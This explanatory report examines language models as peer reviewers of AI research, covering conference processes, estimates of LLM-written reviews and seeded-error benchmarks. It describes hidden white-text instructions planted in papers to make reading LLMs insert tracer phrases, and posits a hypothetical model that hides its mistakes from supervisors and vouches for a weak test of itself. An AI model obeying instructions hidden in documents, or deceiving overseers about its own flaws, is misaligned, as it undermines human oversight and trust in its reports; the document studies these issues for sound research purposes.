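# Language models as reviewers of AI research, including research on their own safety

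## What does it mean for a language model to review research?

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper or grant proposal before it is accepted or rejected. A large language model (LLM), such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a system trained on text to read and write language. Researchers now use LLMs for many parts of reviewing, from correcting a reviewer's grammar to writing the whole review. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) is an unusual case because many of the papers are about LLMs, and some are about whether a particular LLM is safe.

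A reviewer makes two judgements, which the organisers of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, call correctness and significance. Correctness is whether the main claims come with convincing evidence, and significance is whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. The organisers regard correctness as mostly objective but very laborious to check, and significance as entirely subjective. They say research is reviewed because there is far more of it than anyone can read, and because outsiders who cannot assess a paper, such as officials and hiring committees, rely on its acceptance as a sign of quality.

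### From submission to decision

In computer science, conferences review full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of ICML's 2026 staff, nearly all of whom are working researchers.

| Role | Number at ICML 2026 | Task |
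|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 17,886 | Reads and scores papers, recommends a decision |
| Area chair | 1,728 | Oversees the reviews of a paper, recommends a decision |
| Senior area chair | 251 | Supervises area chairs, discusses borderline papers |
| Ethics reviewer | 56 | Comments on papers flagged for ethical concerns |
| Program chair | 4 | Runs the process, makes the final decisions |

Authors submitting to ICML registered a title, an abstract and a list of authors by 23 January 2026 and uploaded the paper by 28 January. The main text could fill eight pages, with unlimited appendices. Review is double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers are not told each other's names, though authors may post the paper publicly in the meantime. Organisers can desk-reject a paper, which means turning it away before any reviewer judges its merits, for instance because it breaks the formatting rules. For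 most papers, authors also had to name one of themselves as a reciprocal reviewer, who must review other submissions as a condition of submitting. Qualified authors with four or more papers had to review as well, so many reviewers had papers of their own in the same round.

Reviewers and area chairs "bid" on the abstracts they felt able to handle. OpenReview, the web platform that runs the process, matches reviewers to papers partly by comparing each paper with the reviewer's publications. ICML asked area chairs to check that every paper had four qualified reviewers.

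ICML reviewers had four weeks. On the review form, they summarised the paper, described its strengths and weaknesses, and rated its soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. They added an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A confidence of 3 meant that the reviewer was "fairly confident" but had not carefully checked the mathematics. ICML expected reviewers to read the whole main text but not necessarily the appendices, where authors tend to put long proofs.

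Because some reviews never arrive, area chairs spent about the next ten days recruiting emergency reviewers so that each paper would have at least three good reviews. Authors then answered the criticism, the reviewer could reply, and the authors could reply once more, with each response limited to 5,000 characters. After that, the reviewers and the area chair discussed the paper privately. The area chair wrote a meta-review, a short text that weighs the reviews and argues for acceptance or rejection, under instructions not to rely on average scores alone. Senior area chairs checked the recommendations, the program chairs made the decisions, and authors heard on 30 April, three months after submitting their papers. ICML accepted 6,552 papers, or 26.6%.

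If a reviewer flags a possible ethical problem in a paper, the area chair decides whether the concern is serious. If it is, two ethics reviewers comment on the paper, but only the program chairs can reject it.

Other conferences vary the scheme. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) rejected some papers for its 2026 conference after a first phase with two human reviews each. *Refining the Review Cycle*, from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), describes a 2026 pilot in which area chairs write a first meta-review before the authors respond. ICLR makes even rejected papers public after the review process ends, with the authors' names.

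### More papers than reviewers

This system depends on unpaid expert time, and submissions have outgrown the supply. ICML received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, nearly four times as many. NeurIPS and ICLR, the other two flagship conferences, have also grown quickly. In the table below, most figures up to 2025 and the 2026 NeurIPS estimate come from *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026). The estimate extends the previous year's growth rate. The last two ICLR figures come from the conference itself.

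| Conference | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 6,538 | 9,653 | 12,107 | 24,661 |
| ICLR | 4,955 | 7,304 | 11,603 | 19,525 |
| NeurIPS | 12,345 | 15,671 | 21,575 | 29,703 (estimate) |

According to a fact sheet from ICLR (2026), submissions to the conference rose by 68% between 2025 and 2026 while the number of reviewers rose by only 18%, although the conference roughly doubled its area chairs. ICLR later reported that the 2026 round took 76,139 reviews, even though authors withdrew 5,042 papers. Part of the shortfall comes from newcomers, since about a fifth of the 2026 submissions needed reviews but had no author on the conference's list of reviewers.

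It is less clear how much of the growth is due to AI. The ICLR organisers note that much of it came before AI tools could contribute substantially to research, but they also say that people can now generate something that looks like a paper without understanding its claims. Jayaram and colleagues also suspect that AI is a cause, but concede that they cannot prove it. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe another complaint from the ICML program chairs, "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers by the same people with small variations on one theme. Whatever the cause, a reviewer with several papers to judge in four weeks has an obvious reason to ask an LLM for help.

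### The jobs an LLM can do

"AI review" can refer to at least eight different jobs:

- Polishing a reviewer's text. The reviewer reads the paper and writes the review, and the LLM improves the language.
- Explaining the paper. The reviewer asks what a method does or how it relates to earlier work, then forms a judgement alone.
- Drafting the review. The LLM lists strengths and weaknesses, or writes the full text, and a person may or may not check it.
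- Commenting on a human review. At ICLR 2025 an LLM read reviews before the authors saw them and privately suggested changes, for example where a comment was vague or the paper had already dealt with it.
- Giving authors feedback before submission. Google's Paper Assistant Tool did this for about 4,500 papers before the ICML 2026 deadline. Only the authors saw the output, as Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, explain.
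- Screening at the desk. Software looks for problems before an editor sends the paper to reviewers. Publishers have long automated simple checks, such as whether an ethics declaration is present. The founders of the Alignment journal, a planned venue for research on making AI systems behave as intended, want an LLM to point editors to errors that they can quickly confirm.
- Screening literature. Here the LLM decides which of many search results belong in a review of the evidence, or sorts them by topic. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers into four classes by title and abstract. The models did not work out for themselves what counts as "AI safety"; Silva wrote the definitions, and describes them as the study's main design decision.
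- Judging other models' research. LLMs can now run experiments and write papers, and another LLM can assess the result. *Mirror*, which describes itself as a fully automated journal, publishes studies of LLMs that LLMs conducted and wrote.

The first two jobs produce an AI-assisted review, in which a person used an LLM for part of the work. Drafting can produce an AI-generated review, whose text and judgements come wholly or almost wholly from the model. The two are hard to separate in practice. Asking a model what a theorem states is a request for explanation, but asking whether the theorem needs its second assumption is already close to asking for criticism. ICML 2026 drew the line at judgement. Some reviewers could use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their prose, but nobody could ask one to find weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors.

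A conference can also commission AI reviews openly. Jayaram and colleagues distinguish an AI reviewer that reports only on checkable matters, such as proofs and experimental design, from one that also gives a rating, and they describe a last stage in which no human decides. Before that stage, as the model takes over reviewing, people who used to review read the AI reviews and decide, as an area chair does. They can still overrule the model, but only if they notice from the reviews, or from reading the paper separately, that something is wrong.

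### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can miss a real error or object to something sound. The error detection rate is the share of known errors that a reviewer points out, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound items that a reviewer flags as errors.

Suppose a test contains 100 proofs, 20 with a known error and 80 correct. An LLM flags 15 of the faulty proofs and 8 of the correct ones. Its error detection rate is 15/20, or 75%, and its false-positive rate is 8/80, or 10%. Of the 23 proofs it flagged, 15 had errors, so an author whose proof is flagged should probably take the flag seriously.

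If an LLM catches 75% of faulty proofs and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones, then among 1,000 proofs of which 20 are faulty, it will flag 15 faulty proofs and 98 correct ones. Only about 13% of its flags are right, and somebody has to check the other 98. A tool can therefore look good on papers chosen because they contain errors and still waste a lot of time on ordinary submissions.

The false-positive rate also depends on whether we count by proof or by paper. Suppose the 80 correct proofs in the first test came from 20 flawless papers, four in each, and the 8 false alarms fell in 8 different papers. The same output then has a false-positive rate of 10% by proof and 40% by paper.

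Measuring how accurately a language model reviews research requires a set of papers whose errors are already known. Researchers can build one by planting mistakes in papers or by collecting retracted ones. This is much harder for papers claiming that a new AI system has no hidden bad behavior, because the researchers who studied the system may not know whether the claim is true.

### Where safety research appears

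Silva defines AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. By that definition, safety papers grew from 0.5% of papers accepted at ten large conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. ICML lists safety as one topic within "trustworthy machine learning", and safety papers go through the same review process as any other.

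Much of the field's research never goes through peer review. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a survey restricted to peer-reviewed work, acknowledges that it misses a significant portion of safety research for that reason. Many results come out first as preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of peer review. Others appear on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers' comments take the place of referees' reports. The founders of the Alignment journal describe this informal review as very fast and very uneven, with a few popular pieces getting deep scrutiny and most getting little expert attention. They also criticize conferences for rushed reviewers and a preference for short-term gains in capability. Some harshness is to be expected because they are building a competitor to all of these venues, but their complaint about rushed reviewers fits the submission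 figures.

AI companies also publish their own research, including system cards, which report on a model's abilities and safety tests. A system card may include an alignment assessment, which studies whether the model behaves as intended, including whether it deceives people or sabotages their work. Such reports often have no outside peer review, and surveys of the field can leave them out. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites because the scholarly database it used omits papers published there. It excluded system cards from its count.

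Safety cases are in a similar position. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists work on safety cases for alignment from AI companies, research groups and the UK's AI Security Institute, and notes that none of it had gone through formal peer review. The paper suggests this may be because AI developers work to very short deadlines. A report published without referees may still be correct, but checking it is left to its readers, who may well hand a long technical report to an LLM.

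### When the subject is also the judge

A language model may review research about itself or a closely related model. Circularity here means using the model's judgement to assess such research.

Imagine that a company's researchers want to know whether their model, Larch, hides its mistakes from the people supervising it. They give it 200 programming tasks that each contain a trap, twice catch it hiding a mistake, and conclude that the habit is rare. A reviewer short of time pastes the paper into Larch and asks whether the test would have caught a model that was good at hiding its mistakes. Larch replies that the test looks thorough.

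An honest Larch would give this reply if the test were thorough, but a Larch that hides its mistakes well might give it however good or bad the test was. The reply therefore gives the reviewer very little help in choosing between these possibilities, which is what the paper is about. The problem can also arise without deceit. If the researchers used Larch to help design the traps, it may miss the same gap when reviewing the paper that it missed when designing them.

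How much it helps to choose a different model depends on how different it is. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share training methods or data, so a newer Larch could have inherited the older one's habits and blind spots. Double-blind review doesn't prevent this, because it hides the authors' names but not the model's. The area chair may not be able to spot the problem either. At ICML 2026, area chairs could not see whether a given reviewer had permission to use an LLM, or which LLM the reviewer had used.

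## How much reviewing do language models already do, and can it be detected?

By 2026, LLMs were probably used in more than half of the reviews at the largest AI conferences. It is much harder to say how often the model also judged the paper. Area chairs cannot watch reviewers work, and reviewers who break a conference's rules have reason not to admit it, so most estimates rely on the text of the reviews.

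Researchers and conference organisers can estimate LLM use from the text of reviews in three ways. Researchers can compare word frequencies across all of a conference's reviews to estimate what share of the text came from an LLM. They can also run each review through an AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether an LLM wrote a passage. Or the organisers can hide an instruction in the papers they send out, so that an LLM reading a paper leaves a recognisable phrase in the review.

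### Word frequencies

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, found that some adjectives suddenly became much more common in reviews for ICLR 2024. A sentence was about 35 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and about 10 times as likely to contain "commendable". People use these words too, so finding one in a single review doesn't show that a language model was used, but their frequency across thousands of reviews is stronger evidence.

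Suppose a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 5% of LLM-written ones. If it appears in 1.4% of the sentences in a new batch, about a tenth of the batch came from the LLM, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%.

Liang and colleagues did this with all non-technical adjectives at once. They took the human frequencies from older reviews that people were known to have written, and the LLM frequencies from reviews that they had an LLM write. From these they computed P(x), the probability that a human sentence contains exactly the adjectives found in sentence x, and Q(x), the same probability for an LLM sentence. (To get P(x), multiply together the frequency of every adjective that appears in the sentence and one minus the frequency of every adjective that doesn't.) If a share α of all sentences comes from an LLM, the probability of sentence x is (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). The estimate is the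 α that makes the whole set of sentences most probable, which means the α that maximises

Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)],

where the sum runs over all the sentences. Liang and colleagues checked the method on mixtures whose true share they knew.

"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" (2024) estimated that LLMs had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences held after ChatGPT came out. The share was highest at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing, and was 10.6% at ICLR 2024. The paper found no such change in reviews for the Nature family of journals.

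These are shares of text, so 10% could mean that an LLM wrote every tenth review, or that it wrote a tenth of each one. The method can't distinguish between these cases or identify which reviewers used an LLM. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews with low confidence scores, and in reviews by people who later did not reply to the authors. This is roughly what we would expect if people use an LLM when they are short of time or unsure of the subject, although the data only show a correlation.

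### Classifying one review at a time

ICLR makes its reviews public, so anyone can run a detector on them. In November 2025, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University became suspicious of some long-winded reviews and offered a reward to anyone who would scan the whole conference. Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, accepted. The company's report, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), reported that 15,899 ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated and that over half of all reviews had some AI involvement. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, a summary of Nature's news story, gives the total as 75,800 reviews.

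Pangram has an obvious interest in this result, and Emi's post ends by urging conferences to adopt AI detection. But the post includes a useful check. The detector gives each review one of five labels, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. When Emi ran it on reviews from 2022, it wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 human reviews as lightly edited by AI, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated.

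If people had written all 75,800 reviews without help, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 76 of them, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 8. These are upper limits, because only a human-written review can be a false positive. If an LLM had written half the reviews, the numbers would be about 38 and 4. So few errors hardly affect an estimate of 15,899, but they matter a great deal if the conference punishes everyone who is flagged.

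A bigger problem is that many reviews are partly human and partly AI. ICLR let reviewers use an LLM to improve their grammar. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja et al., 2026) examines whether detectors can distinguish this kind of help from having the model write the review.

The researchers started with 3,499 reviews from 2013 to 2017, before ChatGPT existed, and had LLMs polish them, expand their main points, or write new reviews of the same papers. They also added some reviews disguised to evade detection, which brought the collection to 50,156. They tested five detectors, two of them commercial. The table shows the share of each kind of review that the two commercial detectors labelled "AI" in the harder part of the test, which used newer LLMs and more varied prompts. The detectors' "mixed" label does not count as "AI".

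| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and an LLM polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| An LLM expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| An LLM wrote it from the paper and the guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| The same, with reviewing advice in the prompt | 99.3% | 95.8% |

The commercial detectors recognise reviews written from scratch by an LLM and rarely flag those written without one. They label about 3% of human-written reviews polished by an LLM as "AI", though the rate depends on the model used. Pangram's rate was 0.5% for reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% for those polished by a Qwen model. Saha and colleagues consider 3% far too high for enforcement, which seems right. If 20,000 reviewers each polished one review with an LLM, as the rules allow, about 600 would be wrongly flagged.

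Careful polishing can't explain the 21% figure. Even if all 75,800 ICLR reviews had been written by people and then polished, an error rate of 3.1% would produce only about 2,350 "AI" labels. But the figure could include reviews like those in the third row of the table, where an LLM expanded a person's main points from an average of 163 words to 679. Pangram labelled nearly all of these "AI", although the basic judgements were human.

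Careless polishing has a similar effect. When Saha and colleagues attached the paper to the request, set a generous word limit or did not tell the model to keep the content unchanged, the LLM often added criticisms of its own. Pangram then labelled around 20% of the resulting reviews "AI". A reviewer could easily make the same request without meaning to break any rule.

The 21% is therefore probably a fair estimate of how many reviews are mostly LLM-written, but not of how many reviewers let an LLM judge the paper. Emi thinks reviewers did let LLMs judge the papers, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, but hurried reviewers may be more generous anyway.

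Reviewers can also disguise generated reviews with rewriting software. Saha and colleagues put generated reviews through Undetectable AI, a commercial service that rewrites text to look human, and Pangram's detection rate fell from 100% to 44.6%, with another 48.2% labelled "mixed". GPTZero still detected 86.7%, but it also labelled 65.6% of the polished human reviews "AI" after they had been through the same service. The three free detectors in the study detected none of the generated reviews after rewriting.

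Other researchers have tried to build detectors that better distinguish polished reviews from generated ones. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares the claims in a review with those in LLM-written reviews of the same paper, on the theory that models tend to make the same points and that polishing keeps a person's own points. It correctly identified about 91% of generated reviews and 92% of polished ones, but it labelled 35% of purely human reviews as polished. That error is harmless if a conference allows polishing, but under a complete ban it would put about a third of honest reviewers under suspicion.

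Neither of two newer detectors reliably distinguishes AI-generated reviews from those that AI only polished. *PeerReveal* (2026), tested on Saha and colleagues' reviews, classified half of the AI-generated ones as merely rewritten. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that when a detector was made strict enough to flag no polished reviews, it missed most of the generated ones.

ICLR used detectors cautiously. It ran two of them on every 2026 review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. The area chairs treated the flag as one sign of a possibly poor review, much as they would treat a very short one. For 2027, ICLR also asked reviewers for the unpolished originals of their reviews, so that the organisers could compare these with the final text.

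### Two detectors, two trends

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) reports the newest figures, obtained by running two detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on several years of reviews. The ICLR 2027 figures cover 125,850 reviews that Gusev collected on 15 November 2026, before the conference had made its decisions. The ICML samples cover only accepted papers, and NeurIPS mostly publishes reviews of accepted papers, so figures for different conferences are not strictly comparable.

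| Conference | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| ICLR 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| ICML 2025 | 35.5% | 16.6% |
| ICML 2026 | 51.5% | 30.2% |

The two detectors nearly agree about ICLR up to 2025. After that, MELD's figure more than triples while GigaCheck's barely changes. Gusev set both to flag only 1 in 1,000 reviews from before 2023, so the gap is not simply due to one detector flagging human text more readily.

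One likely reason is that the two detectors treat mixed text differently. In Gusev's tests, MELD flagged 39.5% of polished human reviews and GigaCheck flagged 7.7%. If reviewers increasingly have an LLM rework their own drafts, MELD's figure will rise, but GigaCheck's may not. If this explanation is right, the share of reviews written outright by an LLM has been fairly stable since 2025, at perhaps a sixth of the total, and most of the growth has been in reviews that people write with an LLM's help.

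I would be tempting to stop there, but GigaCheck misses a lot.

It detected only about two thirds of 5,000 reviews that five LLMs had written from the paper alone, and it processes only the beginning of a long review. MELD detected all 5,000, but its developers trained it on peer reviews from sources they do not name. If the training data included the old reviews that Gusev used to set the threshold, the threshold is too low and MELD's recent figures are too high.

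Gusev also compared the criticisms in the reviews, which helps somewhat in deciding whether the flags reflect more than style. An LLM, GPT-6 Luna, listed the criticisms in each review and matched those about the same problem. (Gusev discloses that LLMs also wrote the paper's code and text.) The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the length of the shorter list. If one review raises four problems and another raises seven, and they share one, the overlap is 25%.

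Average overlap between reviews at ICLR rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. In those years, two reviews that MELD flagged overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. When Gusev had an LLM polish old human reviews, their overlap rose by only 0.5 points, so a shared writing style explains little of the gap. Some reviewers seem to be getting their criticisms, not just their wording, from similar models.

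The rise between the two years is weaker evidence than the comparison within papers. ICLR changed its review form for 2027, asking reviewers for "critical" strengths and weaknesses, and this alone might lead them to name the same big problems. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, which could be due to the new form or to LLM use that neither the reviewer's style nor the detector revealed.

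### The hidden phrases at ICML 2026

ICML used a detection method that does not depend on style. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) proposed hiding an instruction in the paper's PDF, for example in white text on a white background. A person doesn't see the instruction, but an LLM that receives the file reads it and may follow it. In one version, the instruction was to begin the review by citing a made-up source with a random surname and year.

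The organisers choose the phrase at random, so it has nothing to do with how anyone writes. This protects people who happen to write like an LLM. A detector that looks for typical LLM wording will flag them repeatedly.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how ICML looked for reviewers who broke its rules on LLM use. The organisers made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two for each paper. They hid an instruction in each PDF for any LLM reading it to put both phrases in its review. They then searched for the phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use LLMs at all. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

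The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers and removed them. ICML deleted all the reviews of 51 reviewers who had the phrases in more than half of their reviews, and dropped those reviewers from the pool. It also desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, which belonged to the 398 reciprocal reviewers among the 506. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so they had no paper for ICML to reject under this rule. The first version of the post wrongly linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March.

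An honest reviewer is very unlikely to use both phrases by chance. The dictionary's 170,000 phrases form 170,000 × 169,999 / 2, or about 14.4 billion, possible pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary human review contains 8 phrases from the dictionary. Those 8 phrases form 28 pairs, so the chance that they include the paper's pair is 28 in 14.4 billion, or about 1 in 516 million. ICML had roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, so the chance of even one false match among them is about 53,000 / 516 million, or 1 in 10,000. Agarwal and colleagues give the same figure.

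The second phrase makes a false match much less likely. With only one phrase per paper, each of these reviews would have had an 8 in 170,000 chance of a false match, and ICML could have expected to accuse two or three innocent people.

A match is therefore very strong evidence that an LLM processed the paper and that its output ended up in the review. It doesn't show that the review was bad or that the reviewer hadn't read the paper, and Agarwal and colleagues say they make no judgement about quality or intentions.

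The method misses most other kinds of use. A reviewer who asks an LLM to polish a draft without giving it the PDF never triggers the instruction. Someone who asks for an explanation of a theorem may get one without the phrases, and someone who rewrites the model's draft may delete them. Reviewers could also find the hidden text and remove it, and they had a good chance of hearing about it, since it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Finally, the model may ignore the instruction. In ICML's own tests most leading models followed it more than 80% of the time. (Rao and colleagues had reported 98.6% for the made-up citation, with older models.)

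Kim and colleagues give some idea of how much LLM use went undetected. The hidden phrases turned up in about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM, even though the survey excluded those ICML had caught. Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram on a sample of reviews, and it classified only about half of those for papers under the ban as human-written.

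Among reviewers who were allowed limited LLM use, the phrases appeared in 2.9% of reviews, while 91.5% of those who answered the survey said they had used an LLM. Much of that use was polishing or explanation, which the phrases were unlikely to detect. The 1.5% is best understood as the share of reviewers who gave the paper to an LLM and pasted in the answer without much editing. It is a very reliable minimum for LLM use but a poor estimate of the total.

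NeurIPS hid instructions in its papers later in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. The required phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a person might well write unprompted. A match is stronger evidence if the organisers drew from many alternatives and required several phrases. They declined to discuss the details, so outsiders can't do the calculation that is possible for ICML.

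Hidden instructions can also harm authors. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers to Word files, which made some of the NeurIPS instructions visible. Auer assumed the authors had planted them to manipulate AI reviewers and initially rejected the first paper, but withdrew the objection after finding the same thing in a second paper. The NeurIPS committee told reviewers who asked about the instructions not to hold them against the paper, but reviewers who didn't ask would not have known this.

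## Do language models find the errors in a paper?

In most tests from 2026, the best systems found between 64% and 81% of the errors researchers had planted in papers. The rate depends heavily on the model, the instructions and the kind of error, and it is a weaker guide to how well systems find authors' own mistakes.

Researchers get these figures with the seeded-error method, in which they insert a known error into a real paper, have the paper reviewed, and count how often reviews mention the error. Human reviewers also miss errors, so this method avoids using their reviews as the standard of correctness. In the larger tests, one LLM proposes the error, software checks that the altered paper still compiles, another LLM reviews it, and a third decides whether the review describes the error.

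In *ReviewerGPT?*, an early and much smaller test, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers with one error in each. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, found 7 of the errors, and eight other models found none. The six papers with errors that GPT-4 missed did not include a complete proof of the false claim, so GPT-4 would have needed outside knowledge to see the problem.

One of their prompts included an example of such an error. A paper claims that any method of searching a sorted list of m numbers needs at least √m comparisons. But binary search, which halves the list at every step, needs only about log₂ m. For a list of a million numbers, that is about 20 comparisons instead of 1,000. The paper may not contradict itself, so a reviewer who doesn't know about binary search could easily accept the claim.

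Liu and Shah also noticed that GPT-4 did better when they asked it to look for errors than when they asked it to write a review. Later tests confirm that instructions matter a lot.

### 357 errors in 30 preprints

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test so far, in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They took 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine-learning preprints, all newer than the training data of the models they tested. For each paper they prepared one clean copy and three altered copies. Every altered copy had four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one "general issue", such as a contradiction between two sections. Each type of error was "subtle" in one copy, "clear" in another and "blatant" in the third. The total was 357 errors rather than 360, because one astrophysics paper had too few equations for the three mathematical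 errors.

One subtle citation error changed a figure that a preprint had taken from an earlier paper. The preprint said that 14.3% of metal-rich stars have a cold Jupiter, a giant planet far from its star, and the altered copy said 16.5%. The sentence makes sense with either number, so a reviewer would normally have to open the earlier paper to be sure which is right.

A blatant numerical error was much easier to check. The abstract of another preprint mentioned 14 dwarf galaxies, and the altered copy had 140 instead. A reviewer only had to compare the abstract with the main text, which still gave the number as 14, or with a table that still listed 14 galaxies.

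The twelve systems included three leading LLMs, each tested with two sets of instructions. One was a one-sentence request for a journal referee's report, and the other was 978 lines detailing what to check. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Claude Code, an agent that can open files and run programs, and their own system, Skepthical. It combines models from three companies with software that checks equations, recalculates numbers and downloads the cited papers. The table gives the share of all planted errors that each of the main systems found.

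| System | Instructions | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | Built in | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Long | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code | Long | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Long | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |

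With 15 papers in each field, most of these figures are uncertain by 5 to 9 percentage points in either direction. Skepthical's lead over GPT-5.5 in astrophysics is too large to attribute to chance, but GPT-5.5's lead in machine learning could be due to chance.

The last three rows are probably the most relevant to ordinary peer review, because a hurried reviewer is more likely to paste in a paper and ask for a report than to write 978 lines of instructions. With the same one-sentence request, the best and worst models differed by 49 points in astrophysics and 53 in machine learning. So an area chair who learns only that a reviewer "used an LLM" knows very little about how well anyone checked the paper.

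Better instructions helped the weaker models most. The long version of the instructions raised Gemini's detection rate by 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning, while GPT-5.5's rose by less than 1 point in astrophysics and 17 in machine learning. The long version also led Claude Code to write and run 21 Python scripts to check the astrophysics papers, and its detection rate was 61.0%. With a one-sentence instruction, it read each paper and replied without running any scripts, and its rate was 28.8%.

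Skepthical's advantage looks smaller against a well-chosen prompt. Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word version of the instructions, which mainly named the four kinds of error to look for. With it, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 76.1% in machine learning papers, rates too close to Skepthical's to establish a difference, but it also raised more false alarms.

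Two small open models built for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field. One of them was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews but found only 1.7% of the errors in the machine-learning papers. A model can apparently learn to write like a reviewer without learning to check a paper, although this model's small size may also explain its poor result.

LLMs also made most of the judgements about whether a review had found an error. Three models from different companies voted on each one, and Zubeldia and colleagues saw no sign that they favoured reviews by their own model family. One of the researchers checked 132 of the votes, all on one paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

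### Errors in citations

Most systems did worst on citation errors. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of them, while no system in the main comparison found more than 26.7%. Skepthical always downloads the papers cited for the claims it checks, which Claude Code could also have done but never did.

In machine learning this advantage disappeared. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Code each found 58% to 60% of the citation errors with the long instructions, compared with Skepthical's 53.3%. This is partly because more of the errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, could be detected from general knowledge. The researchers counted 14 such errors among the 45 citation errors in machine learning, but only 4 among the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seem to know the machine-learning literature better, which should help them review AI research. But AI papers cite many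 papers published only a month or so earlier, and memory is unlikely to help much with those.

### False alarms

Zubeldia and colleagues also had each system review the clean copies, to count false alarms. They define the false-positive rate as the share of a system's objections to those copies that were clearly wrong. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the clean astrophysics papers, 3 of which (2.8%) were clearly wrong. The usual false-positive rate is the share of sound items that a system flags, which is unknown here because nobody counted the correct equations and citations that Skepthical left alone.

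Excluding the two small models, every system in the main comparison had a rate below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, rates ranged from 3.5% to 22.7%, and GPT-5.5's was 13.0% with the long instructions. The 471-word instructions, which did so well on detection, raised GPT-5.5's rate to 17.1% in astrophysics and 21.4% in machine learning.

Objections to mathematics were by far the least reliable. Across the leading systems combined, 30% of these objections were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine-learning preprints, compared with 3% of objections about general issues.

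The true rates could be higher than these because an LLM first removed the vague objections from each review, and the researchers did not count doubtful cases as false. The judges disagreed much more about false alarms than about detections, and no person checked their verdicts. Skepthical's own mathematics module assessed the mathematical objections, which could easily bias the results in Skepthical's favour.

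### Do other benchmarks agree?

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) present SPECS, a benchmark they built to test their own system, which wrote the official AI reviews for AAAI's 2026 conference. For the benchmark, an LLM made 783 altered versions of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. Some alterations were ordinary technical mistakes. Others weakened the paper's argument ("story"), clarity, experiments or case for being important.

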